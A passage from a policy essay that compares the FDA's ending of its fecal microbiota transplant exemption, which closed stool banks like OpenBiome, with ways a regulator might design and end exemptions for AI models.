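Some insurers require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a prescription before they will pay for it. Approval can come too late, because a patient should take Rebyota within three days of the last antibiotic dose, and Vowst within four. The review *Barriers to Diagnosis and Treatment of Clostridioides difficile Infection* advises doctors to start the paperwork before the antibiotics run out. It also notes that the manufacturers' help with copayments generally excludes people on Medicare or Medicaid. Medicare covers most Americans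 over 65, the age group most likely to die of the infection.

### Patients outside the licences

Neither product is licensed for anyone under 18. Up to 30% of infected children have a recurrence, according to *Fecal microbiota transplantation for pediatric Clostridioides difficile infection*. Studies of FMT in children report cure rates above 80%, though none was a randomised trial. At the peak in 2018, 45 American centers offered FMT to children, but only a handful still do. These centers need a separate donor for each child, and a parent might fail the screening.

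Doctors may legally prescribe a child a product licensed only for adults, but they have no data on the dose, and insurers may refuse to pay. A licence for children could take years or never come. The same review cites a study of 244 biologics approved between 1965 and 2025, of which only 43% were ever approved for children, after an average delay of 9.4 years. With the average delay, Rebyota would be approved for children in 2032.

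Patients with fulminant infection can't wait for a hospital to find and test a donor. They may be in shock, with failing organs and a dangerously swollen colon, and as many as half die within 30 days. In OpenBiome's *Q&A with Dr. Alexander Khoruts, Director of the Microbiota Therapeutics Program, UMN* (2026), Khoruts explains that the licensed products are a poor substitute. Vowst contains spores, which need time to germinate. Rebyota might help, but its dose may be wrong for these patients, and hospitals may not be able to get it quickly enough.

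Khoruts's own hospital keeps frozen stool on site. His team reported in April 2026 that transplants rapidly reduced inflammation in patients with severe or fulminant infection. University of Minnesota Medical School's *Novel treatment protocol developed at the University of Minnesota targets the deadliest* (2026) reports that the transplants also improved survival. The team studied a series of treated patients and did not run a randomised trial, so the size of any benefit is uncertain. But *C. difficile* kills an estimated 15,000 Americans a year, and most of these deaths involve severe or fulminant disease, so even a modest benefit would save many people.

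The FDA may not have intended this result. Christian Lillis, whose mother died of the infection and who heads a patient group named after her, told ContagionLive he thought it was "unintended" (ContagionLive's *Due to FDA Policy Change, Fecal Microbiota Transplants Are in a Tenuous Position* (2024)). But the agency had warning. Colleen Kelly pointed out in OpenBiome's press release on Rebyota's approval that some groups of patients would be ineligible for the new products.

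### Home transplants and online sellers

People who can't get a transplant from a doctor can try one at home, and Undark's *My DIY Fecal Transplant* (2018) is a first-person account of doing so. Some practitioners have also offered transplants that the FDA's policy didn't allow, including some for autism, according to BuzzFeed News' *Shit Stirrers*.

Stool is also for sale online. *Fecal Transplants Deserve “Light-Squeeze” Regulatory Approach* (Williams, 2024) retells the story of a 66-year-old woman in Washington who bought stool over the internet, defrosted it and gave it to herself. It also describes an FDA warning letter to Human Microbes, a company that matches donors with buyers, for selling unapproved drugs and unlicensed biological products. The company's founder claimed that he had asked the FDA about an IND and never heard back.

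All of this happened before OpenBiome closed, so it isn't evidence that closing the bank drove people to home treatment. The only available figure is an estimate of 10,000 home transplants a year, from OpenBiome's early years. Many buyers also want to treat conditions that the exemption never covered. A child with recurrent *C. difficile* whose local hospital has no program is a more likely new customer, and the seller's screening may be much worse than OpenBiome's.

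Williams wants the FDA to accept smaller cohort studies with close safety monitoring instead of large trials. Rebyota's history is a good argument against this, because the treatment looked far better when compared with old medical records than with placebo.

### The case for closing and the case against

The FDA said in its notice that it was excluding stool banks mainly to control "the risks that centralized manufacturing in stool banks presents". It didn't mention protecting Rebyota. The 2020 infections had shown that the risk was real. The FDA asked the banks to work under an IND instead of banning them. An IND would have required a protocol and reporting, and would have allowed the FDA to impose a clinical hold.

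Critics reply that a bank is also the best place to screen donors. A 2019 international consensus conference called for centralised banks as the safest and most cost-effective way to supply stool. When the FDA first proposed excluding banks from the exemption in 2016, *FDA Announces Draft Guidance That Would Limit Enforcement Discretion for FMT* (Sachs, 2016) already raised concerns about safety and access. The following year, a working group convened by the National Institutes of Health recommended a framework that would have let stool banks keep serving patients, according to Scientific American's *A Clarification about Fecal Microbiota Transplantation*, which presents OpenBiome's side.

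The companies' argument concerned both unlicensed competition and the enrollment problems that Citeline reported. The point about competition is right in principle, but fairly little money was at stake by 2023. If all of OpenBiome's treatments that year had been sales of Rebyota at list price, Ferring would have earned about $34 million, while Lietzan put the cost of developing a drug at hundreds of millions of dollars. Khoruts also reports that poor sales and patent disputes have since deterred investors, so removing the competition did not make these products a success.

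Children and patients with fulminant disease were never part of the licensed market, so a stool bank that served only them would have taken almost no sales from either company. The FDA's last extension was close to this arrangement. It protected the companies' market and kept a treatment available to the sickest patients, but it lasted only two months, November and December 2024.

The European Union, by contrast, covers donated stool in its new regulation on substances of human origin, along with breast milk and other materials from the body. Khoruts credits the EU with trying to preserve access while leaving room for licensed medicines. The review *Clostridioides difficile infections and beyond* calls the American position paradoxical, because the country has two carefully tested products but narrower access than before.

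It was reasonable to require an IND from a supplier that served thousands of patients. The mistake was letting distribution end before there was a working replacement for patients the licences didn't cover.

### Three ways to end an AI exemption

The FDA's exemption covered treatment, while companies ran their trials separately under INDs, so ending the exemption didn't stop any trials. An AI exemption could easily mix the two, because a developer that tests a model on 5,000 paying customers is collecting evidence and running a business at the same time. If such an exemption ended for everybody once one company had a licence, that company's rivals would have to stop their trials. A regulator should therefore keep permission to run a trial separate from permission to serve customers, and end only the second once a product is licensed.

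**A fixed end date** is the simplest design. Customers know how long they can rely on the product, and the developer has a reason to finish its trial. But the regulator has to choose the date at the start, when it knows least. It will also be tempted to extend the date whenever users complain, as the FDA did twice in the autumn of 2024. For AI the period has to be short. If METR's trend holds, the length of the tasks public models can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so a five-year exemption would outlast several generations of models.

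**Ending the exemption at the first licence** keeps unlicensed products available until there is a licensed one to replace them. However, some people may be unable to afford the licensed product, and others may fall outside the licence. A hospital that can't send its software to an outside company's servers, for instance, couldn't use a licensed model that runs only there. Ending the exemption this way also greatly rewards the first developer to be licensed, which encourages hurried applications. The exemption should end only for customers whom the licensed product can serve.

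**A cap on users** forces a supplier into fuller oversight once it grows past a set size. Suppose the FDA had let each supplier provide up to 5,000 treatments without an IND. OpenBiome averaged about 6,000 a year over its first decade, so it would have reached the cap years before Rebyota's approval, when it was smaller and changing the rules would have disrupted fewer hospitals. The cap would also have limited how many patients were exposed to one supplier's mistakes.

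A cap on the number of customers for an AI model would be easy to check, because the developer can count accounts on its own servers. But one customer can run a thousand copies of the model at once, so the regulator would have to limit total use as well. It would also have to count companies under common control as one customer.

A cap seems the best of the three for the start of an exemption, because it stops a product from becoming too widely used to withdraw. But a cap doesn't determine when the exemption should end for the people under it, so it has to be combined with one of the other two.

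### A sunset clause tested on fecal transplants

A sunset clause ends a rule automatically unless someone renews it. The table shows when each group of patients would have lost access to banked stool if the FDA had put one of three versions of the clause in its July 2013 policy, and when each group actually lost it. The first version ends the exemption after five years, and the second ends it with the first licence. The third ends it for each group 12 months after the FDA licenses a product for that group.

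| Patients | After five years | At the first licence | 12 months after a licence for that group | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with recurrent infection that is not severe | 18 July 2018 | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2023 | 31 October 2024 |
| Children with recurrent infection that is not severe | 18 July 2018 | 30 November 2022 | Not yet | 31 October 2024 |
| Anyone with severe or fulminant infection | 18 July 2018 | 30 November 2022 | Not yet | 31 December 2024 |

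The five-year clause would have been the worst for patients, leaving all of them without banked stool for more than four years before the first licence. At its average pace, OpenBiome would have supplied about 26,000 treatments in that time. But the FDA would almost certainly have renewed the exemption, and renewal might have been useful if the agency had asked for something in return, such as a patient registry.

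Under the second version, everyone would have lost access on the day the FDA licensed Rebyota, before most hospitals could have ordered it. Children and patients with fulminant disease would have lost access two years earlier than they did.

The third version looks much better. Adults would have had to switch 11 months sooner than they did, which would have helped Ferring and Seres. Patients without a licensed product would still be able to get banked stool today. The 12 months would have given hospitals and insurers time to prepare. It would be fairer to start the 12 months only when Medicare covers the product, since some patients can't use a licensed treatment until then.

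The third version has a weakness too, because the exemption for children might never end. Ferring would have little reason to pay for a trial in children while a bank sold stool for them at a fifth of the price, and OpenBiome would have no reason to run one either. The FDA could renew the exemption for each group every two years, and only if the supplier had entered its patients in a registry or a trial. Some doctors might also describe an ordinary case as severe to get cheaper stool. In 2024 OpenBiome required doctors to confirm the diagnosis, and a regulator could check a sample of cases.

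The same clause could work for an AI model that finds software flaws. If a rival won a licence to serve large companies, the developer of the unlicensed model would have to stop serving those companies after a notice period. It could keep serving other users, such as volunteers who maintain free software, until someone was licensed to serve them. The notice period could be shorter than 12 months, because switching software suppliers usually takes less time than persuading an insurer to cover a new drug.

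### Models already in wide use

A licensing law for frontier models would face a harder problem than in OpenBiome's case, because millions of people already use the models it would cover. If Congress permanently exempted every existing model, developers would rush to release new ones before the law took effect, but without any exemption, all users would lose access on the first day. Anthropic's customers experienced a similar cutoff in June 2026, when the company shut off Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter.

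The FDA faced the same choice in 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs worked. The agency had already approved thousands of drugs on evidence of safety alone. It left most of them on sale while outside experts reviewed them, then withdrew those that failed. The review took about two decades.

An AI regulator could copy the method but would have to work much faster. It could let developers keep serving existing users if they applied for a licence within, say, six months, and it could review the most dangerous functions first. Developers couldn't retrain the model or give it new tools while they waited, since either change would extend the old exemption to a new product. Developers also tend to retire their closed models after a year or two, which would remove much of the backlog.

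Ending access to an AI function should usually do less harm than ending access to stool for transplants. Most people who lose a model's hacking function can still use the model's other functions or an older model, whereas a patient with fulminant infection has no earlier version of the treatment to return to. But some organisations may depend on the function for their own defence, and they need time to find a replacement before access ends.

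### Open-weight models

OpenBiome could stop shipping stool and recall what hospitals had in their freezers. A developer that has published a model's weights can't cut off the supply or recall the copies, because anyone who has downloaded the files can copy and run them without the developer's help. An exemption that allows publication is therefore permanent, even if the regulator gives it an end date.

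As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. If the gap is six months, then on METR's trend an open-weight model would handle tasks about a third as long as the best public closed model, or roughly nine hours compared with 27. It would reach 27 hours six months later, but closed models would by then handle even longer tasks.

This gap limits what a regulator can achieve by ending an exemption for a closed model. If it withdraws a closed model that finds software flaws, anyone may be able to download an equally capable one six months later, probably with weaker safeguards. Some of the closed model's former customers would switch to it, much as some patients might turn to online stool sellers. Attackers could use it too, and defenders would have lost six months of repairs. The regulator should weigh these consequences before it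 ends access, and consider the gap when it sets the notice period.

A government could still control some use of open-weight models. Many customers pay a hosting company to run these models, and the government can require large hosts to have a licence, keep records and switch off dangerous functions. The FDA similarly sent its warning to Human Microbes, not to the people using stool at home. This approach would miss private copies and foreign hosts, which a determined attacker would use.

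A developer that wants to publish its weights could first offer the model only on its own servers, under a cap, and publish after the trial if the regulator agrees. This would delay publication and lose the developer some goodwill among researchers who want the files. Until the weights were published, however, the regulator could still end the exemption and expect the model to go out of use.
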